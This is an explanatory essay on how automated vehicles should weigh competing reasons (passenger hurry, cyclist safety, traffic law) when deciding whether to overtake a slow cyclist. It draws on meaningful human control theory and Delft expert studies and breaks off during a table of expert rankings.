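# How automated vehicles should rank competing human reasons during a manoeuvre

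## The decision: a slow cyclist, a double yellow line and four kinds of reason

An automated vehicle has software that does some or all of the driving. Engineers sort these vehicles by level of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2 a human still counts as the driver and must supervise the software constantly. At level 3 the software drives but may prompt the human to take over, and at levels 4 and 5 no human needs to be ready to do so. At any of these levels, the software that plans a manoeuvre has to serve people who want different things. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a manoeuvre, such as a cyclist's safety or a passenger's appointment. Usually the reasons favour the same manoeuvre, since nobody on the road gains from a collision. When they conflict, the people who build and regulate the vehicle need a way to rank or weigh them, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers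 have proposed quite different methods.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built several studies around one such conflict. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, described it to the experts they interviewed roughly as follows. A passenger with an important meeting is riding to the office in an automated vehicle. At its present speed, the vehicle will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed on a two-way road with solid double yellow lines, which traffic in either direction may not cross. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for now.

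Behind the cyclist, the car travels at half speed, so each minute there delays the passenger by thirty seconds. If the cyclist never turns off, the remaining 20 minutes become 40. The experts did not know how much time the passenger had to spare, so two minutes behind the bicycle might mean a missed meeting or only a missed coffee.

*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on the same overtaking decision, traces the scene to a video of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. In the video, the car stayed behind a cyclist for a long stretch of a road that looked fairly narrow, although the oncoming lane was visibly clear. The speeds vary between studies. In *CARE-Drive* the cyclist rides at 13 km/h under a 50 km/h limit, while in one of the Delft simulations the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace, under a 30 km/h limit. A result from one version of the scene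 does not automatically apply to another, because waiting looks worse the slower the cyclist is.

### Four options

The interviewers framed the choice as affecting three people. The passenger wants to get past, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the vehicle, and the road policymaker, who had the lines painted, wants everyone to keep to their own lane. The interviewers then showed three possible continuations, each of which goes against what one of them wants. If the vehicle stays behind the cyclist, the passenger doesn't get past. If it overtakes within its own lane, the cyclist doesn't get a safe distance. If it moves into the opposite lane, it breaks the policymaker's rule.

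*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer set of four trajectories. A trajectory is a planned sequence of positions and speeds over time. The vehicle can overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. The rest of this discussion uses these four options.

Giving the cyclist a larger gap means crossing further over the line. The simulated lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and the car in *CARE-Drive* is 1.8 metres wide. That leaves 1.7 metres for the bicycle, its distance from the road edge and the gap between bicycle and car. Once that space is used up, every extra ten centimetres for the cyclist puts the car ten centimetres further into the opposite lane. On this road, giving the cyclist more room therefore conflicts directly with the traffic rule. The passenger's meeting has little bearing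 on the size of the gap, because a small-gap pass and a large-gap pass get the passenger to the office at nearly the same time.

In the interviews, staying behind counted as the option that respects the cyclist. In the simulation study, Suryana and colleagues describe it as neglecting both the cyclist and the driver, because a car that stays behind a bicycle for a long time makes the rider uneasy. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they differ on whether the cyclist wants the car to keep its distance or to pass.

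### Why this is not a crash dilemma

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, recall that early ethical writing on automated driving concentrated on fictional emergencies in which a crash is unavoidable and the vehicle can only choose whom to hit. These resemble the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. In 2018, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich turned attention to ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, cite him for the point that such situations are far more common than these emergencies, have lower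 stakes and are more complex.

The cyclist case shows where the complexity comes from. Nobody has to get hurt, the options differ by centimetres and seconds, and the harms are mostly risks and annoyances. In a crash dilemma the vehicle must make one immediate, final choice, but a vehicle behind a cyclist can always wait a second and reconsider, though each wait adds to the delay. The choice also recurs. A human driver makes it case by case, while a manufacturer makes it for every vehicle that runs the software, so a small unfairness to cyclists is repeated on every road with a painted line.

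The case also differs from the emergencies that regulators already use as benchmarks. The United Nations guidelines on automated driving compare a vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver when, for instance, another car cuts in ahead. Suryana and colleagues call those situations ethically straightforward because everyone involved benefits if the vehicle brakes in time, whereas better braking doesn't settle whether the vehicle should cross the yellow line.

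### Levels of driving and levels of reasons

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels of task. Strategic planning covers the whole trip, including the route and the time of arrival. Tactical manoeuvring covers what to do around other road users, such as whether to overtake or yield. Operational control is the steering and braking from moment to moment. The higher levels constrain the lower ones. For example, a plan to be at the office on time affects whether the driver overtakes, and the decision to overtake affects how far the driver turns the wheel.

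Michon's three layers described what a driver does. Philosophers working on automated driving later used them to sort the reasons behind what a vehicle does, and added a normative level above them for reasons drawn from morality, law or social norms. Some papers call these moral reasons. The revised scheme can include the reasons of people who aren't driving. For example, a legislator's reason for painting a double line can bear on where the car goes.

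The reasons in the example then fall out as follows.

| Reason | Level | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids crossing the double line | Normative | Staying behind |
| The passenger has a meeting | Strategic | Any of the three overtakes |
| The cyclist needs room on this stretch of road | Tactical, with a normative duty not to harm behind it | A large gap, or staying well back |
| The ride should be smooth, without hard braking or a swerve | Operational | Steady following, or a pass that begins early and gently |

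The kinds of reason are harder to separate in practice than the rows suggest. Suryana and colleagues placed their experts' remarks about comfort, including one about harsh braking, at the strategic and tactical levels and none at the operational level. Their coders also disagreed a good deal. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and another pair reached 0.62 for tactical ones. The values were only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 for operational ones. The coders reached a consensus through discussion, but if trained readers cannot reliably tell a strategic reason from one at a neighbouring level, any method that ranks reasons by level will be uncertain too.

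A reason is also distinct from the behaviour it supports. Slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and the pedestrians' safety is the reason for it. The distinction matters because the same reason can support opposite behaviours. In the interview study, one expert thought the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist for safety, because overtaking is risky. Another cited safety as a reason to overtake, because a slow-moving car disrupts the traffic around it. Programming the vehicle to put safety first therefore doesn't settle whether it should overtake. The same reason can also apply at different levels. Efficiency is a strategic matter when the vehicle picks a route and a tactical one when it decides whether to pass.

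Philosophers also distinguish justifying reasons from motivating reasons. A justifying reason is a fact that supports an act, whether or not it moves anyone, while a motivating reason is a consideration that moves a person to act, even if it doesn't justify the act. Fear of being late for a meeting may well move a passenger to grab the wheel and cross the line, but whether the meeting justifies crossing is an open question. Suryana and colleagues state that they mean justifying reasons, but they mix the two senses by defining their four levels in terms of "motivations" and "intentions". This mistake is easy to make because the simplest way to find out what supports an act is to ask people what would move them to do it.

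### Meaningful human control

Sorting reasons into levels does not settle whose reasons should govern the vehicle. The Delft studies base their answer on the idea of meaningful human control, which arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. The worry was that a machine might do something terrible and no human could fairly be held responsible, a problem called a responsibility gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the idea into a philosophical theory in 2018, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues later restated it for automated driving.

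The theory sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to behave according to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that any potentially dangerous event can be connected to someone in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. If the vehicle clips the cyclist's handlebar during a small-gap pass, tracing requires that someone in that chain knew the software made such passes and accepts having to answer for them.

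On the tracking account, people control a car to the extent that its behaviour varies with what they have reason to want. They don't have to operate it, whereas an engineer would normally say that a driver controls a car by causing it to turn. The policymaker has some control over the vehicle behind the cyclist if the vehicle keeps to its lane because of the line and would stop doing so if road workers removed the line. The passenger can also have some control.

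That makes tracking attractive for highly automated vehicles, but it does not settle what a vehicle should do when reasons conflict. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from the expert interviews that the relevant reasons sit at several levels, depend on context and often apply at the same time. Two vehicles behind the same cyclist could respond to these reasons differently. One stays behind until the double line becomes broken, then passes. The other makes a large-gap pass whenever the opposite lane is empty and holds back when a lorry appears. Both adjust their behaviour to human reasons and would adjust again if the facts changed. They differ in which reason they put first, and both would meet a requirement that vehicles merely respond to reasons.

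A defender of the theory can reply that tracking requires an *appropriate* response to the *relevant* reasons, and that one of the two vehicles must be responding inappropriately. That may be right, but judging which response is appropriate requires a ranking of the reasons, which somebody still has to work out.

### What "priority" can mean

People who agree that the cyclist should have priority may still disagree about what the car should do, because "priority" can mean at least four different things.

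Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, no gain on a lower-ranked reason can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Suryana and colleagues propose this for the cyclist, writing that vehicles must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users before the interests of better-protected ones such as passengers.

A less strict method gives each reason a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in a sum. A large gain on a reason with a low weight can then more than make up for a small loss on one with a high weight. In the simulation study, Suryana and colleagues start by giving the policymaker, driver and cyclist a third of the total weight each.

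*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores each person's reason between 0 and 1 as the vehicle drives. Each reason has a threshold, which is its lowest acceptable score, and the vehicle plans again if a score is below its threshold.

The last arrangement, familiar from law, is a default rule with listed kinds of exception. In the interview study, Suryana and colleagues make legal compliance the default and allow a departure only if safety is fully maintained and the departure serves the public. The passenger's meeting alone would therefore not justify crossing the line.

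Some invented scores, which leave out the cyclist, show how much these methods can disagree. Staying behind scores 1 on the traffic rule and 0.2 on the schedule, while a large-gap pass scores 0.3 on the rule and 1 on the schedule. Strict priority for the rule selects staying behind, even if the passenger is on the way to a hospital. Equal weights select the pass, by 0.65 to 0.60, but weights of 0.6 for the rule and 0.4 for the schedule select staying behind, by 0.68 to 0.58. A threshold of 0.25 on each reason rules out staying behind and allows the pass. A threshold of 0.4 rules out both, which leaves the vehicle with no acceptable plan and no instruction about which reason to sacrifice. The default rule keeps the vehicle in its lane, whatever the scores, until someone can name an exception that fits.

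Working proposals tend to mix the four. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues instruct the AI models to put avoiding physical harm first in every case and to weigh everything else. Strict priority for safety seems to need a threshold. Any pass adds at least a little risk to the cyclist compared with hanging well back, so a vehicle that put safety strictly first and had no notion of "safe enough" would never overtake. The experts who accepted an overtake in the interviews gave such a threshold without being asked, saying that the opposite lane had to be clear or the distance from the cyclist adequate.

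## Ordering reasons by how close they are to the action

Two vehicles can both respond to human reasons and still treat the cyclist differently, so the tracking condition needs a way to order those reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) proposed a proximity scale, which orders reasons by their distance from the vehicle's behaviour. An intention to turn the wheel now is close to the action, while a society's rule about where cars may drive is far from it.

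### From the turn of a wheel to the norms of a society

The idea comes from the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight. The intention to open the door coincides with the movement of the hand, while the intention to see the film exists hours before the person acts on it. Anscombe thought that intentions mainly make behaviour intelligible, and she left its physical causes to other kinds of explanation. This view suits automated driving because the passenger behind the cyclist may have a meeting that explains why the wheel turns, even though the passenger isn't touching it.

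In the 1980s Michael Bratman added an account of plans. On his view, an intention about the future resists reconsideration and rules out other intentions that clash with it. Someone who plans to be at the office by nine can't sensibly also plan to be eating breakfast across town at 8:55. Joseph Raz had argued in 1975 that rules and norms also count as reasons for action, because they organise people's smaller decisions much as plans do.

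Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place these reasons on one scale, according to their distance from the action. Michon's operational tasks, such as steering and braking, correspond to intentions for the present moment, and his strategic tasks correspond to plans. Norms and values are further still from the action. The scale measures distance by time and complexity. A plan usually precedes the behaviour it explains by longer than an intention to steer does. It is also more complex. A plan to drive home includes taking a certain road, which in turn includes particular turns and changes of speed, whereas an intention to brake doesn't break down any further.

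The scale depends only on the order of the reasons, not on how long each takes to affect the action. A rover on Mars may respond to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late, but the command is still closer to the rover's behaviour than the purpose of the mission is. The scale is also continuous and is divided into classes only for convenience, which may be part of why Suryana's coders had such trouble telling neighbouring levels apart.

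In one driving example, a vehicle steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave because she is going home, and she is going home to get to bed early, so that she will be rested the next day and do well in her profession. Each reason explains the same movement of the car, but is further from it than the one before. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who give the example, borrow Donald Davidson's image of an accordion to describe how the explanation can stretch or shrink.

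Drivers and passengers typically hold the near reasons, while governments hold distant ones and express them as laws. A person can also hold a distant reason without any near ones. For example, a train passenger plans to arrive at a certain time but has no intention about when the train should brake. The passenger in the cyclist case is in much the same position, at least until they become impatient.

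### Two drivers and a wreck in the fog

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add a procedure to show how a designer might use the scale. The vehicle acts on the nearest reason that does not conflict with any more distant one.

Two fictional drivers serve as test cases for this ordering. One of them, Lucy, is driving home in thick fog and steers for herself because she distrusts the autopilot. The car lets her, because no reason further from the action forbids it. Then a wrecked car appears in her lane. Lucy hasn't seen it and means to drive straight on, which conflicts with her own plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. If a regulation had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would have followed the same procedure and stopped her from taking the wheel.

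John comes to the same spot with the autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, and when the car slows down he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest. Unlike in Lucy's case, where one of her own reasons defeated another, a duty to rescue held by society defeated everything John wanted that evening.

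Mecacci and Santoni de Sio contrast these cars with the Tesla in a fatal crash of 2016, whose sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver had chosen to give up the controls, but he also intended to arrive alive. The car could not detect that these two intentions now conflicted, although it could have been built to slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided the added automation makes the car respond better to what people have reason to want.

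### A map, with the ranking added afterwards

The priority that John's car gives to distant reasons over near ones comes entirely from its procedure, not from the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer this procedure as one example. They note that it favours safety and social rules over individual freedom, and that a different policy could put some near reasons first and give users more control. They say a theory of meaningful human control should help designers prioritise reasons, but they leave open which reasons a given vehicle should track, a question on which reasonable people may disagree.

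A reason's distance from the action on the scale describes how it explains the action. A policy that ranks reasons needs a further argument for why one should take priority. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) still describes the scale as abstract, although he reports that he and his colleagues have since extended it to include the vehicle and its surroundings.

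Suryana and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their interview study, read the scale as an instruction to respond to the nearest reason unless a more distant value overrides it. The procedure instead gives distant reasons strict priority, so a distant reason wins whenever it conflicts with a nearer one. Suryana and colleagues' reading still requires someone to specify when a distant reason overrides a nearer one.

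When the car is behind the cyclist and the opposite lane is empty, a gentle pass with a large gap keeps the ride smooth, which is the nearest reason, gives the cyclist room, and helps the passenger get to the meeting. Only the double line counts against it. Two people can agree completely about how close each reason is to the action and still disagree about whether the line overrides the others. One who thinks the line exists to prevent head-on collisions may say it doesn't, since nobody is coming, while one who thinks a car should not decide when a law has served its purpose will say it does.

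Under strict priority for distant reasons, the vehicle stays behind in this case, but the same rule causes problems in others. Suppose that road workers replace the double line with a broken one, making overtaking legal, but oncoming traffic leaves space only for a small-gap pass. The meeting, a strategic reason, is more distant than the cyclist's need for room, a tactical one, so the vehicle would squeeze past. A designer can avoid this by redescribing the need for room as a duty not to harm people, which is more distant than the meeting. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result depends on which one the designer happens to use.

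The scale also gives little help when two distant reasons conflict. If the passenger is bleeding badly and on the way to hospital, a duty to save life supports crossing the double line, but traffic law forbids it. Ranking moral values as more distant than laws, because laws usually stem from them, would mean that a value overrides the law made to serve it whenever the two conflict. The vehicle would then obey the double line only where safety already required it to.

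### Adding the reasons up

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, turned tracking into a formula and tried it on an overtaking manoeuvre. They describe the work as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for traffic. In their model, the degree of control is the sum of a tracking score and a tracing score, and the tracking score is itself a sum:

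Tracking = R_safe(t) + R_dur(t)

Here t is time. R_safe is a tactical reason, the general wish to avoid causing an accident or making anyone feel unsafe. It ranges from 0 to 1, increasing with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and decreasing with the car's speed. The formula uses the logarithm of each distance, so an extra ten centimetres raises R_safe much more when that distance is small than when it is large. R_dur is a strategic reason, the driver's intention to complete the route quickly. It falls as the car takes longer to pass the cyclist and as its speed moves away from the driver's preferred speed.

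The tracing score multiplies the vehicle's or driver's knowledge by its capacity to do the task. Calvert and Mecacci chose multiplication because knowing how to drive is useless without the capacity to do it, and vice versa. They assume that the people responsible know their role, and leave that part of tracing out of the score.

Calvert and Mecacci then simulated a level 4 vehicle that met a cyclist 200 times. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second, weaving somewhat unpredictably, and the car's target speed was 12 metres per second. The car had a minute to pass at each encounter and did not reassess a pass once it had begun. If the cyclist moved into its path, the model recorded a bad experience, which lowered the car's capacity score and added a centimetre to its target gap for later passes. Bad experiences became rarer over the run, and the car passed sooner. Calvert and Mecacci stress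 that their parameter values are arbitrary and that the case only demonstrates the mechanism.

The car overtakes when 2 × knowledge × capacity × R_safe (the safety score) is greater than R_dur. R_dur measures how well the car is serving the wish for a quick trip, so it drops while the car waits. When R_dur has dropped to 0.6, a new vehicle, with the model's starting knowledge of 0.4 and a capacity of 1, needs an R_safe above 0.75 to overtake. If it waits until R_dur reaches 0.4, an R_safe above 0.5 is enough. A vehicle whose knowledge has risen almost to 1 needs only a little over 0.2 at that point.

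The effect of experience is easier to defend than the effect of waiting, since a practised vehicle may judge gaps better. If a pass was too risky a minute ago, the passenger's impatience does not make it safer for the cyclist now, and the rule sets no separate minimum for safety.

The sum also gives the tactical and strategic reasons equal weight wherever they lie on the proximity scale. Calvert and Mecacci say they know of no evidence for or against equal weights. They left out laws, norms and moral standards because these were too complex to model, so the distant end of the scale is missing. The centre line appears only as an edge to keep away from, and the safety score would fall by the same amount beside a broken line as beside a double one. In their scene the lane has just enough room for the pass, so the conflict between the cyclist's space and the traffic rule never comes up.

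### When road users want different things

The cyclist and the passenger are both close to the action, so their reasons can't be ranked by distance. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, published in 2023, considers this kind of conflict at a zebra crossing. It arranges the people involved in a pyramid, with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at level 1, the people in vehicles at level 2, the manufacturers' designers at level 3 and the road authority at level 4. The traffic system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above it.

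A pedestrian who crosses lawfully gets priority, and control of the car is taken from a driver who refuses to stop. If the pedestrian stands on the crossing merely to hold up traffic, that intention conflicts with the law, so the people in the vehicle decide what to do. They may sound the horn or steer carefully around the pedestrian, within legal limits. They may not hit the pedestrian, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies.

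The paper says that pedestrians sit below drivers in this pyramid because of a moral decision to favour more vulnerable people, not because of proximity. Both are about equally close to the vehicle's behaviour. The paper also says that the theory takes no position on which values should come first, which fits the reading of the scale as a map.

The same rule keeps the vehicle behind the cyclist, though this may benefit nobody on the road. If the cyclist wants the car to keep well back, it does. If the cyclist is tired of being followed and wants the car to pass with plenty of room, the car would have to cross the double line, which conflicts with level 4. The choice then moves up to the passenger, who also wants to cross the line, but this conflicts with level 4 too. The vehicle therefore stays behind the bicycle, although both people would prefer it to pass.

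A manufacturer could respond by programming its cars to cross the line as human drivers often do. According to the 2023 paper, the company would be legalising a common offence on its own authority, even though the rule was made democratically. On the paper's account, a human driver may still break a traffic rule to avoid a substantial risk if no lawful means is reasonably available, the breach is no greater than necessary and the driver can answer for it afterwards. Swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision could meet those conditions, but being late for a meeting is hardly a substantial risk.

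### Is the passenger's hurry a reason at all?

All of these proposals treat the passenger's wish to be on time as a reason the vehicle should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the intentions, plans and goals that make up the proximity scale are not strictly reasons. At best they are close to motivating reasons, whereas the vehicle ought to track justifying reasons.

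The argument comes from theories of responsibility, which are also the source of the idea of responding to reasons in meaningful human control. Those theories explain why a person with an irresistible addiction isn't in control. The person has plenty of motivating reasons, including a strong desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy the desire, but can't act on the good reasons for stopping. Control must therefore mean responsiveness to justifying reasons, since otherwise the addict would count as fully in control.

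Veluwenkamp keeps the proximity scale but places both kinds of reason at every distance along it. The driver who steers right to do well at work has a distant motivating reason, and she may be wrong that steering right helps.

A passenger's wish to hurry can rest on two kinds of mistake. The passenger may have the facts wrong, and still want to hurry because they haven't seen the message cancelling the meeting ten minutes ago. Or they may misjudge what the facts justify, and think that arriving in time for coffee is worth frightening a cyclist. In both cases, a vehicle that tracks the wish will overtake for a bad reason. A passenger may also have an excellent reason to hurry but no wish to, because they are asleep in the back.

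This is a difficulty for Calvert and Mecacci's formula. R_dur records elapsed time and desired speed, so it has the same value for a passenger with an urgent appointment as for one who dislikes bicycles. They remark that a society might allow more freedom to drivers rushing to an emergency room than to those rushing to work, but the formula does not represent this difference.

Veluwenkamp's further objection concerns whose reasons they are. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it. I have a reason to visit my mother because she is *my* mother, and a stranger doesn't share it. An agent-neutral reason applies to anyone in the same circumstances. If the only reason for the visit is the happiness it produces, a visit to somebody else that produced as much would do just as well. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise happiness, holds that all moral reasons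 are agent-neutral.

Proponents of meaningful human control have used tracking to help decide who is responsible, on the principle that the people whose reasons the vehicle follows are in control of it. That works only if reasons belong to particular people. Suppose the vehicle passes the cyclist with a small gap to save time and clips the handlebar. If lost time matters simply because it is bad for anyone to lose time, then saving it was as much the designer's reason as the passenger's, and a court couldn't tell from the reason whom to hold responsible.

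Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which commits them to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They can track motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but then they lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Or they can use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which Veluwenkamp finds most plausible. The vehicle would then respond to the relevant facts and justifying reasons, no matter whose they are, and investigators would look separately for the person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it.

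A defender of the original theory could point out that the 2018 statement of the tracking condition, in *Meaningful human control over autonomous systems*, already required a response to relevant *moral* reasons and to relevant facts in the environment. That is closer to Veluwenkamp's position than the later talk of intentions and plans. The defender could also argue that a passenger's wish is itself a fact that deserves some weight, because people are entitled to decide how to spend their mornings and would find it unpleasant to have to justify hurrying to their car. This reply gives the wish some weight on an open road, where granting it harms nobody, but it doesn't show that the wish can justify putting a cyclist at risk.

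In practice, passengers can tell a vehicle whether they are in a hurry, but it can't easily check whether they ought to be. Somebody also has to decide in advance which facts would justify passing closer or crossing a line. Calvert's 2025 framework still describes tracking as adherence to both human reasons and intentions.

Even a complete list of justifying reasons might not produce a decision. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), Atay Kozlovski argues that reasons can fail to determine what a system should do, and that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. One possible example is a passenger hurrying to see a dying parent in a car that could save time by passing a cyclist closely enough to frighten them badly. The passenger's hurry and the cyclist's fright are both real reasons, and there may be no common measure for weighing that fright against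 a few more minutes at the bedside.

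## How eighteen experts ranked the reasons in the cyclist case

Even if reasons alone can't settle what the vehicle should do, engineers still have to program something. They could base a ranking on the judgement of people who work on automated vehicles. Suryana and colleagues invited 35 experts to discuss the cyclist case and interviewed the 18 who agreed, of whom twelve were academics and six worked in industry. They included a motion-planning researcher, a traffic psychologist, a specialist in the ethics of AI, two safety consultants and a researcher in law.

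Suryana and colleagues found the first participants through their own professional networks and others through those participants' referrals. They sent invitations to seven countries and say the group came from seven, but their list of participants covers only four countries, with seven people in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. They therefore present the results as Western views.

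Experts from a country where cars rarely give way to bicycles might rank the people in this case differently. One Dutch participant, a social scientist, pointed out that a cyclist in the Netherlands usually keeps riding until a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, while in California this could seem improper or even immoral. Suryana adds in his dissertation that experts don't speak for the general public, and suggests choice experiments with ordinary people to learn their preferences.

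### Thirteen categories of reason

Each interview lasted about 45 to 60 minutes. Before showing the cyclist case, the interviewer asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects should matter. The researchers split the answers into separate statements and recorded the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, the person whose reason it was, and its level. For example, if an expert wanted the vehicle to avoid harsh braking, the behaviour was gentle braking, the reason was comfort, the person was the passenger and the level was tactical. When an expert recommended something without saying why, the coders inferred a reason from the rest of the answer.

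They then grouped similar reasons into thirteen categories. The levels in the table are those at which the experts' recommendations fell.

| Category | Levels | Example of what an expert wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Normative, tactical, operational | Obey signals and signs |
| Social appropriateness | Normative, tactical | Drive politely, without threatening anyone |
| Environmental impact | Normative, strategic | Keep traffic moving smoothly to save fuel |
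| Fairness | Normative, strategic, tactical | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth |
| Efficiency | Strategic, tactical | Avoid hesitation that holds up traffic |
| Acceptance | Strategic, tactical | Drive in a way passengers will go on trusting |
| Cultural adaptation | Normative, strategic, tactical | Follow local habits about giving way |
| Safety | All four | Leave extra room where the view is blocked |
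| Interaction management | Normative, strategic, tactical | Signal manoeuvres so that others can anticipate them |
| Comfort | Strategic, tactical | Avoid harsh braking |
| Continuous control | Operational | Monitor the surroundings without a break |
| Control transition | Operational | Warn drivers in good time before they must take over |
| Vigilance and readiness | Operational | Don't rely on a driver to stay alert |

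All thirteen categories had come up by the fourteenth interview, which Suryana and colleagues take as a sign that the main themes had stabilised. But five of them (environmental impact, acceptance and the three that are only operational) were each mentioned by only one expert in this part of the interviews, so a nineteenth expert might have added another. The researchers say that the list is not exhaustive and that a missing level means only that no expert mentioned it.

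### Why the level does not give the rank

Reasons can't be ranked by level, from normative at the top to operational at the bottom, because safety appears at all four levels. Safety is the operational reason for detecting a sudden obstruction early, while a passenger's wish to arrive sooner is a strategic reason. A vehicle that ranked reasons by level would therefore put arriving sooner above detecting the obstruction.

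The experts' comments on rule compliance were also spread across levels. Several described obeying traffic law as a duty to society, which is normative. One wanted the vehicle to behave like a "good driver" whom others can predict, which is tactical. Another wanted it to warn nearby vehicles when somebody runs a red light and to record the offence, which the researchers counted as operational. All three recommendations serve respect for traffic rules, so ranking by level would give the same reason three different ranks.

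Efficiency can also be either strategic or tactical, and Suryana and colleagues think it could even be operational in some situations. Five saved minutes are worth the same to the passenger whether the vehicle saves them by choosing another road or by overtaking a bicycle. A reason's level helps a designer identify which part of the software has to respond to it, but doesn't determine how much the reason should count.

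The number of experts who mentioned a reason doesn't show how important it is. Only one expert recommended continuous monitoring, but a vehicle that didn't monitor its surroundings could neither protect the cyclist nor stay behind the line.

### What the vehicle will do and what it should do

The interviewer next showed the experts the video of the car behind the cyclist and asked them to predict what everyone on the road would do, and why. Some experts also said what the vehicle should do, and the researchers kept these recommendations separate from the predictions.

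Experts who predicted that the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist mostly said that its makers had programmed it to obey the law, or that it would avoid a risky manoeuvre. Those who predicted an overtake often expected an impatient driver to take over the controls to avoid being late for work. But arguments that the vehicle *should* overtake were mostly about other people: the traffic stuck behind, the cyclist's stress at being followed closely, and the extra emissions. In Veluwenkamp's terms, the predictions cited motivating reasons and the recommendations cited justifying ones. Being late for work explains why someone might cross the line, but the experts mostly gave other reasons to justify doing so.

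Only the legal specialist said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. This expert argued that manufacturers already program vehicles to follow traffic rules and should continue doing so. Suryana and colleagues cite six other experts who favoured overtaking, even across the double line. The interviewer hadn't asked for recommendations at this stage, so the remaining eleven may have had views they didn't volunteer.

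Later in the interview, each expert ranked three ways the vehicle could continue: staying behind the cyclist, passing within the lane, and passing in the opposite lane. Suryana includes this question in his dissertation, but the study's analysis of the cyclist case ends with the question before it. The published results therefore omit the most direct evidence of what the eighteen experts wanted the vehicle to do.

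The experts disagreed partly about the facts of the scene. A British safety consultant said that the law there allows drivers to overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph, and so expected the vehicle to pass. Others assumed that the rule was stricter but that a driver could take over, as at level 2. When experts assumed that nobody could take over, they considered further reasons, such as emissions and whether people would accept such a cautious car. Two experts could therefore agree on how much the passenger, the cyclist and the law each mattered and still predict different manoeuvres.

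Experts on both sides cited safety, partly because they had different people in mind. Those who expected the vehicle to stay behind were thinking of a collision during the pass. Among those who wanted it to overtake, one stressed an adequate distance from the cyclist, two thought steady traffic was safer for everyone, and another worried about the workload of a driver following a bicycle for a long time. An instruction to "put safety first" doesn't specify whether the safety of the cyclist, the drivers in the queue or the person at the wheel takes priority.

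The researchers also inferred priorities from these arguments. If an expert accepted crossing the line because it would make the cyclist more comfortable, the coders ranked the cyclist's comfort above the rule. If an expert rejected the overtake because the rule outweighed the driver's wish to save time, the coders ranked the rule above efficiency. The researchers concluded that the experts put safety first, considered efficiency and comfort only if the manoeuvre was safe, and treated obedience to traffic rules as conditional.

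The conclusion about safety has the best support because several experts explicitly stated it as a condition. The others are less certain. Someone who would cross the line on an empty road to relieve a nervous cyclist may think the benefit outweighs a harmless breach, without putting a cyclist's comfort above the law in general. Experts who gave several reasons for overtaking also presented them as equally important, which fits a weighted sum better than a strict order.

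### Seventeen rankings and a refusal

The researchers used inference but also asked the experts directly. The interviewer described what the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker each wanted, and asked whose wishes should matter most. In this description, the policymaker wanted the car and the bicycle to keep to their own lanes "for everyone's safety". Seventeen experts gave a ranking.

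| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

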